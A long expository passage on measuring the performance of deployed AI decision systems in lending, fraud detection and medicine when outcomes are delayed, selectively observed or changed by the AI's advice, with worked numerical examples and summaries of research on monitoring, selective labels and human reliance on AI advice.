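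When the study estimated the score from proxies instead of outcomes, the estimate was too high in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception came under the strongest noise. In the first period without drift, the estimate was 0.751 and the actual score was 0.524. More than three-quarters of that gap arose because proxies and outcomes measure reliability on different scales. The proxies gave a reliability of 0.77 because little had changed, while outcomes gave 0.18 because the model had never been good at finding fraud. The error was largest, and mattered most, under concept drift. By day 150, the actual score was 0.008, but the estimate was still 0.294, the same as without drift.

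Solozobov did not set the thresholds for any real deployment. The model was so weak that even complete, up-to-date outcomes would have scored only about 0.66, so the evidence could never have counted as sufficient. A fraud team could use the four parts as a checklist, but it would have to choose its own thresholds.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A fraud team can also estimate accuracy directly from the probabilities that its AI states. Suppose the AI flags 100 of 10,000 payments, with an average fraud probability of 70%, and passes the other 9,900, with an average of 0.5%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas, which amount to adding up probabilities:

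- Flagged payments that are fraudulent: 100 × 0.70 = 70
- Flagged payments that are legitimate: 100 × 0.30 = 30
- Frauds that the AI passed: 9,900 × 0.005 = about 50

The team can therefore expect the AI to catch 70 of about 120 frauds, or 58%, and can calculate this before any chargebacks arrive.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that the method works if the AI is calibrated on current payments, but the team can only check calibration on old ones. Covariate drift may leave calibration intact, as it did when the factory closed and the lender's forecast correctly rose to 8.8%. Concept drift destroys calibration without any sign in the AI's confidence.

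An AI can also be too confident from the start. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, a neural network's raw confidence tends to overstate its accuracy. Applying the same correction to every class can still leave large errors for rare classes, so the paper corrects each class separately. Frauds and defaults are usually rare, so forecasts that match outcomes well overall could still match them poorly among the riskiest cases.

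### Alarms that allow repeated checks

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful changes. Their method therefore tests whether the model's errors have increased, which requires at least some outcomes. They also want people to be able to check the test's results as often as they like.

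Ordinary tests are unsuitable for repeated checks because false alarms accumulate. If monthly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 71% after two years.

*Testing by betting* solves this problem. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the risk is above its limit. For a limit of 10%, each loan multiplies the gambler's money by

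1 + *λ*(*z* − 0.10),

where *z* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler has to choose before seeing the result. With *λ* = 0.5, a default multiplies the money by 1.45 and a repaid loan multiplies it by 0.95. If exactly 10% of loans default, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair or unfavorable game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The lender can therefore check the gambler's money after every loan and raise an alarm at $20. If the risk never exceeds 10%, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%.

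Suppose the lender applies this rule to the 60 loans a month that officers approve against the AI's advice, and 9 of each month's 60 default.

| Matured cohorts | Defaults so far | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 60 | $2.07 |
| 2 | 18 of 120 | $4.29 |
| 3 | 27 of 180 | $8.89 |
| 4 | 36 of 240 | $18.40 |
| 5 | 45 of 300 | $38.11 |

The alarm comes with the fifth cohort. An ordinary confidence interval would have put the default rate above 10% after the third, but the lender could have trusted that result only if it had planned to look just once. The alarm takes two months longer because it has to remain reliable whenever the lender looks.

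The lender must count each loan on its due date, as in a true-up. Otherwise, nine early defaults in a row would raise the gambler's money above $20, even though only 5.9% of the cohort's 700 loans eventually defaulted.

A *confidence sequence* gives the same protection through intervals. The lender calculates a new interval after each cohort, and there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average up to its cohort. The lender raises an alarm when the lower end of an interval rises above 10%.

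GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to monitoring software, points out that a long record of good results can delay this kind of alarm. If the default rate is 5.9% for 12 months and then jumps to 15%, the average over the whole period will take another ten months to pass 10%, and the lower end of the interval will take longer still. Averaging only the most recent months would help. The gambler has a similar problem after losing almost everything in the good months, so the lender should regularly start new tests, even though this raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

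### Paying for a few early outcomes

These alarms don't shorten the wait for outcomes. The lender's fifth cohort of overrides matures 13 months after the officers approved the first one. But some outcomes exist long before anyone reports them, and an organization can pay to find them. A fraud team could phone a random sample of cardholders and ask whether they made a particular payment, instead of waiting for chargebacks.

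Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more from such a sample by using the prediction-powered correction to combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. They then build a confidence sequence from the results. Their limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are poor, because the true outcomes correct for prediction errors, but poor predictions can still delay the alarm.

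In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to images until a classifier's average error passed its limit at step 600. A monitor given one true label and 15 predicted labels at each step raised an alarm at about step 760. With only the true labels, the alarm came at about step 800, and with no true labels, it never came during the test. Adding predicted labels to the true ones cut the delay by about a fifth, from 200 steps to 160. In a test on a language model that answered questions, it cut the delay from 250 steps to 220. These gains are useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would make the delay longer.

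GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an AI assistant that has 100 conversations a week. A second AI checks all of them for made-up information, and people review 20. The alarm threshold is an error rate of 30%, with a 30% chance of a false alarm. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, ordinary weekly intervals gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the prediction-powered monitor gave none.

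In a second run, the true rate started to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in about week 18. The monitor gave its alarm in week 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. Part of the delay came from averaging over all the earlier weeks. The ordinary intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed.

Random samples are also inefficient when failures are rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, checking 200 random payments by phone will find about two frauds. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes checking the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty of the performance estimate. The checks begin when that uncertainty passes a threshold, because the error of an estimate made without true outcomes can grow steadily.

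Lenders have less to gain from paying to learn outcomes early. No one can find out in March whether a borrower will lose a job and default later in the year. The lender can only buy a better proxy, such as the current bank balances of a random sample of borrowers who agree to share them, and would still have to check how well that proxy predicts default.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the lender thinks its AI has a 20% chance of failing this year. Half of the possible failures would change the applications in ways that its monitor always detects. The other half would leave the applications unchanged, so the monitor would raise an alarm only by chance, 5% of the time, as it would if the AI were working. After an alarm, the chance that the AI is failing rises from 20% to 72%. After a year without an alarm, it falls only to 11%.

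Some failures show within days, and a lender whose monitor raises an alarm shouldn't wait nine months to investigate. But a monitor that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the AI isn't failing. The evidence is weaker when a larger share of failures leave the applications unchanged. The figure for that share here is invented. In fraud it may well be more than half, because criminals try to make their payments look ordinary. A lender could begin to estimate its own share by checking which of its past failures, confirmed by defaults, its monitor would have detected at the time.

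## Whether outcomes reveal what the other decision would have led to

Defaults can confirm that an AI has failed, but only on loans the lender made. The lender in the example has complete results for its 700 loans and none for the 300 applicants it turned down, 60 of whom the AI had recommended.

### Refused loans never default

People have *selective outcomes* when their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records when an officer had refused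 a loan that the AI would have approved.

The lender can still calculate a range for the default rate among the applicants the AI recommended. Officers approved 640 of those 700 applicants, and 32 defaulted. If the other 60 would all have repaid, the rate is 32 / 700 = 4.6%. If they would all have defaulted, it is 92 / 700 = 13.1%. The break-even rate of 10% lies between the two, so even with a complete record of outcomes, the lender can't be sure that approving everyone the AI recommended would have made money. More applications would not narrow the range if the proportions stayed the same.

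The AI's approvals would have lost money overall only if at least 39 of the 60 applicants whom officers refused against its advice had defaulted. That is hard to believe, since only 5% of the others it approved did. But the 60 never got loans, so the record puts no limit on their default rate and can't show whether officers were right to refuse them. The record is almost as unhelpful about the AI's advice to decline. Of the 300 applicants it advised declining, officers approved 60, and 9 of those defaulted. The other 240 never got loans, so the default rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 3% to 83%.

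If the lender had always followed the AI, it would have made the 60 recommended loans that its officers refused instead of the 60 that lost $3,000. The refused loans would have earned $6,000 if everyone had repaid and lost $54,000 if everyone had defaulted, so the lender would have ended up between $9,000 better off and $51,000 worse off. It would have done better with the AI's choices if fewer than nine of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted. D'Amour shows that the width of such a range depends on how many cases the AI would have approved and the person refused. If officers had refused only 30 of the AI's recommended applicants, the range would be half as wide.

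Regulators face the same difficulty. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that judgments about whether a system is accurate enough for the EU's AI Act may be wrong if they rest only on the outcomes people happened to observe.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A loan applicant can repay or default only if the lender approves the loan. In medicine, most patients have an outcome whichever decision is made, but the AI's advice can change it.

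Suppose a hospital's AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra care, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 18 of the other 900. Doctors act on every warning and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | If doctors ignore the warnings | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
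| Share of deteriorating patients whom the AI had flagged | 69% | 36% |

Judging by outcomes alone, 90 of the 100 warnings look like false alarms, although 30 of those 90 patients avoided harm because of the warnings. The AI also seems to miss most of the patients who deteriorate. If a hospital switched it off for these reasons, 30 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate. A lender can have the same problem when its officers call risky borrowers and agree on a new payment schedule, because the AI's forecasts look worse the more often those calls work.

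### Predictions that confirm themselves

The opposite error is more dangerous because the AI looks good while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict which patients will survive six months, and treats only those with good forecasts. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

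With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the result might be:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (untreated) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model now ranks patients better. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. This measure rises from 60% to 71% because the hospital has widened the survival gap that the model predicted.

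van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without any unusual numbers. They assume that the hospital used to treat everyone alike, and that the model now divides patients by a single yes-or-no characteristic. If the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and the hospital reserves it for patients with good forecasts, the ranking measure can't fall, however many patients lose out. Nor does a rise prove harm. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same policy could improve the ranking and save lives. Someone has to know what the hospital did before to tell the two apart.

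Checking calibration would reveal the change in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survive. But a team that mistook the gap for ordinary drift might retrain the model on the new data. The retrained model would predict 20%, which would be accurate for as long as the hospital withheld the treatment.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not improved any treatment decisions. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. The result does not carry over to a lender's choice between approving and refusing. There the AI forecasts what will happen if the lender makes the loan, and a refusal produces no outcome that could contradict the forecast. A lender's AI can therefore stay calibrated and still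 be useful. If it also decides which borrowers get a helpful phone call, its forecasts should become less accurate when the calls work.

In the extreme case, acting on a wrong prediction makes it look correct. Suppose an AI predicts that 100 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest will not recover, when 20 of them would have recovered with continued care. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, every prediction will appear correct, although only 80 were. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models of recovery after cardiac arrest could perform about equally well on patients with known outcomes but make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown, so the known outcomes gave no good reason to prefer one model.

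*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separately evaluates patients with and without an observed recovery outcome, using experts' estimates of what would have happened to those without one. This is better than ignoring those patients, but experts who share the AI's pessimism will tend to confirm its predictions.

### Comparing strict and lenient officers

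One remedy uses differences in how strict decision-makers are. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would refuse, so the lender can see whether they repay. Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method on this idea for bail decisions, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they return.

Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two officers. The lenient one approves 800 and the strict one approves 600. The comparison then has four steps:

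1. Take the lenient officer's 800 loans, of which 72 defaulted.
2. Rank them by the AI's risk estimates from the day of the decision, and remove the 200 riskiest.
3. Count the defaults among the 600 that remain. Suppose there are 28.
4. Compare this with the strict officer's 600 loans, of which 42 defaulted.

The AI started from the lenient officer's approvals and chose better than the strict officer, and the 14 fewer defaults are worth $14,000. The number of loans has to match because an officer who approves fewer people will usually have fewer defaults without being any better at judging risk.

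In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions in New York City could have reduced misconduct by up to about 25% while jailing as many people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people with no more misconduct. These figures come from simulations in which the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on released defendants with similar records. The results are strong evidence that judges misjudged many cases, but the exact figures depend on those estimates.

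The method works only if cases are assigned to officers at random. If the lenient officer gets the easier applications, the comparison is unfair. The method also provides no information about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. The 600 loans in step 3 reflect that officer's judgment as well as the AI's, so they don't show how the AI would do alone.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the random assignment as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This allows estimates for more cases under further conditions, one of which is that officers must still decide differently on similar applicants. If every officer refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy, nobody learns whether those applicants would repay. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in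 the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the unanimous human decision as if it were the outcome. This is reasonable if the officers agree because of their expertise, but circular if they share a prejudice.

Officers may differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. The strictest judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable. The most lenient finds 330 and 180 liable. The two judges must disagree about at least 400 people, although their totals, 590 and 510, differ by only 80. A researcher who assumed that the strict judge had merely added 80 borderline cases, and used those cases to explain later differences between the caseloads, could reach a badly wrong conclusion.

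### Weighting by the chance of approval

The lender could also use the applicants it approved to stand in for similar ones it refused, with the same kind of weighting that Dhama proposed for late fraud reports. Suppose that its records divide the 700 applicants the AI recommended into two types:

| | Recommended | Approved | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 600 | 580 | 23 |
| New job | 100 | 60 | 9 |

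Each loan to someone with a new job then counts for 1 / 0.60 = 1.67 applicants, and each loan to someone with a steady job for 1.03. In general, the estimated default rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *y* / *π*,

where *N* is the number of recommended applicants, *π* is the share of similar applicants whom officers approved, and *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The sum covers only approved loans. Here it gives 23.8 + 15 = 38.8 defaults among 700, or 5.5%, a little more than the 5.0% among the approved loans.

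Based on the same figures, an estimated 6.8 of the 60 refused applicants (11.3%) would have defaulted, so officers would have been right to refuse them as a group. But nine of the 60 applicants they approved against the AI's advice defaulted, so the lender would still have done about $2,200 better by following the AI every time.

All this assumes that among applicants with the same recorded details, the officers' choices were unrelated to risk. That is a strong assumption, because officers often override an AI for reasons they don't record. *Triage Score* (2026) relies on a similar assumption to compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. As with late fraud reports, weighting also fails for any group with no outcomes.

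### Limiting how different the refused applicants can be

A compromise is to assume that refused applicants may be riskier or safer than similar approved ones, but only up to a limit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting the range of results that such a limit allows. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets the limit with a number Γ. The odds of default for refused applicants can be at most Γ times those for similar approved applicants, and at least 1/Γ times. If *p* is the default rate among approved applicants of one type, the rate among refused applicants of that type lies between

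*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*).

With Γ = 1, this is the weighting assumption. With Γ = 2, the default rate is between 8% and 26% for refused applicants with new jobs, and between 2% and 8% for those with steady jobs. The 60 refused applicants as a group would have had a default rate between 6% and 20%, so the lender can't tell whether refusing them was right. But the default rate on all 700 of the AI's recommendations would be between 5.1% and 6.3%, well below 10%.

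People can't determine the right value of Γ from the data, so they have to choose it from what they know about lending. It is often more useful to ask how large Γ would have to be to reverse a conclusion. The AI's approvals would lose money overall only if the odds of default among refused applicants were about 17 times those among similar approved ones. An officer would have to be remarkably perceptive to separate applicants that well. But a small difference in the odds would be enough to reverse the conclusion that refusing the 60 was right.

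Some missing outcomes exist and can be looked up. A hospital, for example, may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for care. Mansouri shows that it should first look up the cases where the outcome is most uncertain and would most change the measured loss, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test, the researcher hid known loan repayment outcomes, then revealed about 16% of them in this order. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the largest losses, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. A lender can't look up how a loan it never made would have ended. It might find out whether a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but a different loan on different terms is only a proxy.

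### Approving a few refused applicants at random

The lender could also get the missing outcomes by approving, each month, 12 of the 60 applicants whom officers want to refuse against the AI's advice. After a year it would have made 144 such loans. If 22 of them defaulted, the default rate would be 15.3%, with a 95% interval from about 10.3% to 22.1%. That would be just enough to show that these applicants lose the lender money.

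The test would cost 22 × $900 − 122 × $100 = $7,600, and the last loans would mature 21 months after it began. If the refused applicants had been good risks, the test would have paid for itself. The test would also narrow the range for the AI's advice to approve, from 4.6–13.1% to about 5.5–6.5%, leaving aside chance variation among the other loans.

The result would also suggest that the lender should lend only when the AI and the officer both approve, rather than trust either one alone. The 60 applicants a month whom only the AI would approve default at about 15%, as do the 60 whom only the officers would approve, and the lender loses money on both groups. The lender could not have learned this from its ordinary records, however long it waited.

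A lender that approves some applicants below its usual cut-off to learn whether they repay can reduce the cost by choosing which ones to approve. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how far below the cut-off the lender goes and how often. The paper also considers options between approval and refusal. A smaller loan might be one, but people may repay $500 more reliably than $5,000, so the result may not show whether they would have repaid the larger loan. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the expected score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. That cost is low, but the simulation did not measure the full effect on cash collected.

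The chief objection to randomizing decisions is that some people should not be included. A loan that an applicant can't repay harms the applicant as well as the lender, and no hospital should withdraw life support at random. Randomizing is easiest to defend in close cases, where the loan officer and the AI disagree and neither has a strong reason.

### Giving the AI to only some officers

If the lender mainly wants to know whether the AI's advice improves its decisions, it can show that advice to officers for a random half of applications. Officers still make every decision, so the lender doesn't have to approve anyone an officer wants to refuse.

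*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this comparison works even though refused applicants have no outcomes. Suppose each half has 1,000 applications.

| | Loans | Defaults | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without the AI | 700 | 49 | 651 |
| Officers with the AI | 700 | 41 | 659 |

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 applicants in either half would have repaid. But the applications were divided at random, so the number, *G*, should be about the same in both halves. Officers without the AI refused *G* − 651 good applicants, and officers with it refused *G* − 659, which is eight fewer whatever *G* is. The AI therefore prevented eight bad loans and eight mistaken refusals, worth 8 × $900 + 8 × $100 = $8,000.

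The calculation assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision. Telling borrowers that the AI predicts they will default might change how they behave. The calculation also assumes that decisions don't influence each other. Officers who learn from the AI on some files may apply what they learned to the rest, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing which people get access to a model, rather than which cases it is used on, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did. This reduces the spillover but requires more cases.

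Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score in a random half of cases. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and 25% of cases with it. The score changed some decisions, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how well the judge identified which defendants would cause trouble. They describe these results as an illustration based on interim data.

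They also calculated a range for how the score would have done alone, and found that it would have set cash bail for more people who didn't need it. For new violent crime, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge. This is weaker evidence against the score than it sounds, because the main comparison counted both kinds of mistake equally. Only 5% of cases involved a new violent crime, so almost any extra use of cash bail counted as a mistake. Among cases where the judge did not see the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge set it in 25%. A less strict cut-off might have done better. The difference in rates may also partly explain why the result looks so different from the one in New York, where Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate.

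The main drawback of randomizing access is the time it takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 49 to 41 defaults per 1,000 applications, the lender would need about 10,500 applications in each half. At 1,000 a month this takes 21 months, plus nine for the last loans to mature, and the lender may have replaced its AI by then. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to run the new model on cases from the old trial and use whether its predictions were correct to set bounds on how much better or worse the results could have been. This requires assuming that a more accurate prediction doesn't lead to a worse decision, which is often but not always true.

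### What would settle the question

Whether AI advice helps people and whether they should follow it more are separate questions. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyzed a study of melanoma diagnosis where the researchers knew the right answer for every case, so no outcomes were missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, clinicians' probability estimates scored 0.084 higher with the AI's support than without it. The AI alone scored 0.021 higher than clinicians with its support, a gap that chance could just about explain, and 0.033 higher than clinicians who also saw its explanations, a gap that chance could not easily explain. The AI's support helped clinicians, but they would probably have done better by following it more.

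When outcomes are selective, the question determines which method to use.

| Method | Was the AI accurate? | Was the officer right to follow or override it? | Did having the AI help? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing strict and lenient officers | Partly | Partly | No | Needs random assignment of cases |
| Weighting | Yes | Yes | Only if some officers lack the AI | Ignores what officers know but don't record |
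| Limits on hidden differences | As a range | As a range | Only if some officers lack the AI | Someone has to choose the limit |
| Random approvals | Yes, for the applicants included | Yes, for the applicants included | No | Some of the loans will be bad |
| Random access | As a range | As a range | Yes | Needs many cases |

A lender deciding whether to let officers override the AI should randomize approvals where the two disagree. To decide whether to pay for the AI at all, it should randomize access to the AI and compare profits. To check whether the AI is too strict, it would also need to lend to a few of the 240 applicants whom both the AI and the officers would refuse. A fraud team could let through a random 1% of the small payments its AI would block, which would limit the loss on each fraud to the size of the payment.

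A clinic should usually randomize access to the AI's advice and record outcomes for all its patients, including those who never received the treatment. The AI's accuracy after deployment can't replace those outcomes, since its predictions may become less accurate when its advice helps patients and more accurate when it harms them.

An organization that can't randomize anything should report how much the cases whose outcomes it never saw would have to differ from the ones it did see to change its decision. The lender can safely conclude that the AI's approvals made money overall, because only an implausible difference would overturn that, but not that its officers were right to refuse the 60.

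## Whether people adjust their reliance when feedback is late or missing

Suppose the lender has solved its measurement problems. In December it learns that 9 of the 60 applicants with new jobs whom it approved on the AI's advice have defaulted. These loans lose money at a 15% default rate, but knowing this doesn't help the lender if its officers keep approving such applicants as they did in March.

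### Experiments with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with AI advisers that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the first three, students at a US university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard enough that students in the first two experiments got only about half of them right. The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

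The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched to the AI's side.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | AI always right so far | AI right half the time | AI always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students unsure of their last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
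| 2: students unsure of their last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students sure of their last answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students sure of their last answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: adults recruited online, mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned which students got feedback. With about 50 students in each group, the gap between 38% for the good AI and 48% for the bad one could easily have arisen by chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. But the results do make it unlikely that a good record increased the AI's persuasiveness by more than about 10 percentage points, compared with 46 points when students had feedback.

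The third experiment also tested an AI that only stated an answer, which is closer to a lender's AI that prints "approve" at the top of a file. With feedback, 25% of students followed the AI that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

Students learned from feedback how much to trust the AI in general, but not when to trust it. In the last conversation of the third experiment, the AI always argued for a wrong answer against students who were confident of the right one. Of the students who had seen it succeed four times, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not been told how well it was doing. Officers who learn that an AI is usually right may likewise become worse at catching its occasional mistakes.

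People also trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust in an AI through experience rather than gain it.

Some students noticed that something was wrong. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of the always-right AI's arguments against their own answers but only 53% of the always-wrong AI's. By the last conversation, they followed both equally. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them then followed it. A lender therefore can't assume that loan officers who voice doubts about the AI are relying on it less.

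The experiments were artificial. The AI was instructed to mislead, students earned nothing for right answers, and everything happened in one sitting. Loan officers also know more about lending than most students know about physics, although students who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade.

The most important difference is probably that a failing AI is much harder to spot in lending. If 15% of the loans it recommends default, the other 85% still turn out well for the borrower. An officer who saw the results of four such loans at once, as students saw four answers, would see no defaults 52% of the time. She would therefore learn far less from prompt feedback on single loans than the students learned from theirs.

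### Taking agreement for accuracy

An officer with no outcomes still has her own opinion, and she can use it to judge the AI. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people without feedback trust advisers who agree with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer. This is more sensible than it sounds. If an officer is right with probability *a* and the AI is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

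*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*b*.

For an officer who is right 80% of the time, an AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with her in 74% of cases, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree in 62%. If she judges them by how often they agree with her, she will underrate both but correctly prefer the better one. The difference in agreement is the difference in the AIs' accuracy multiplied by 2*a* − 1, where *a* is her own accuracy. If she is right only half the time, this factor is zero, and good and bad advisers agree with her equally often.

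Earlier experiments gave a more hopeful result. Pescetelli and Yeung first had 46 volunteers judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. Volunteers could tell better advisers from worse ones with or without feedback. This may be because they were right about 70% of the time on their own, so an adviser who agreed with them was more likely to be right. In the conversations with GPT-4.5, the researchers chose questions so that each student started out wrong on half of the first four and disagreed with the AI on half, which meant that agreement was no guide to the AI's accuracy. Confidence was not much help either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

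Agreement is misleading when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. Suppose the officer and one AI are both right 80% of the time and err on the same applications. They will always agree. A better AI, right 90% of the time with independent errors, will agree with her in 74% of cases. If she judges by agreement, she will choose the less accurate AI, which can never correct her. In their later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made advisers' errors overlap with those of the volunteers, and trust without feedback became distorted as expected.

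An AI that learned from loan officers' past decisions will probably share some of their errors. Officers may then become more confident in it because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong. An AI that disagrees with them about a whole class of applicants may be more useful, but lenders can only find out from the outcomes.

Agreement between different parts of an AI can sway people in the same way. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, and showed half of them the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photographs and from the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, people who could see them followed 80.0% of the AI's correct advice, compared with 70.8% for people who couldn't, but overrode only 25.0% of its wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. Seeing the verdicts disagree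 made almost no difference.

Accuracy still rose by about 4 percentage points when the verdicts agreed, because participants followed the AI more and it was right more often than they were. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, showing them the agreement would make their decisions worse. Both verdicts came from GPT-5.1, so they could easily share an error. A lender whose AI displays two matching risk scores should tell loan officers whether the scores come from independent sources.

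### Late feedback and misplaced blame

People may draw the wrong lesson from late feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, cite work by the psychologist Robin Hogarth and others that distinguishes "kind" settings, where feedback is accurate and prompt and people learn well, from "wicked" ones, where it is noisy or delayed and they learn badly. Lending is a wicked setting because defaults arrive late and depend partly on luck.

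In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a short delay in a naval battle game. Each of 26 players played six games with two AI advisers. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes a game, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players received a final score at the end of each game.

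The timing of the defense affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defense and delayed their attack instead, which they were less likely to do after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong part of their strategy and therefore corrected the wrong adviser.

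This reading is plausible, but the experiment does not show that delay was the cause. No group received immediate feedback for comparison, and everyone could see a running score during the game. The researchers inferred blame from changes in tactics, but a player who delays an attack may just want to keep aircraft in reserve for defense. The poorly trained advisers also appeared in the easiest games, so players tended to score well with them, and even a careful player could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the results.

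Lenders can similarly misjudge an AI when the economy changes. If a recession begins after a lender installs a better AI, defaults will rise and loan officers may blame the AI. If the economy improves, they may credit a bad AI for the drop in defaults.

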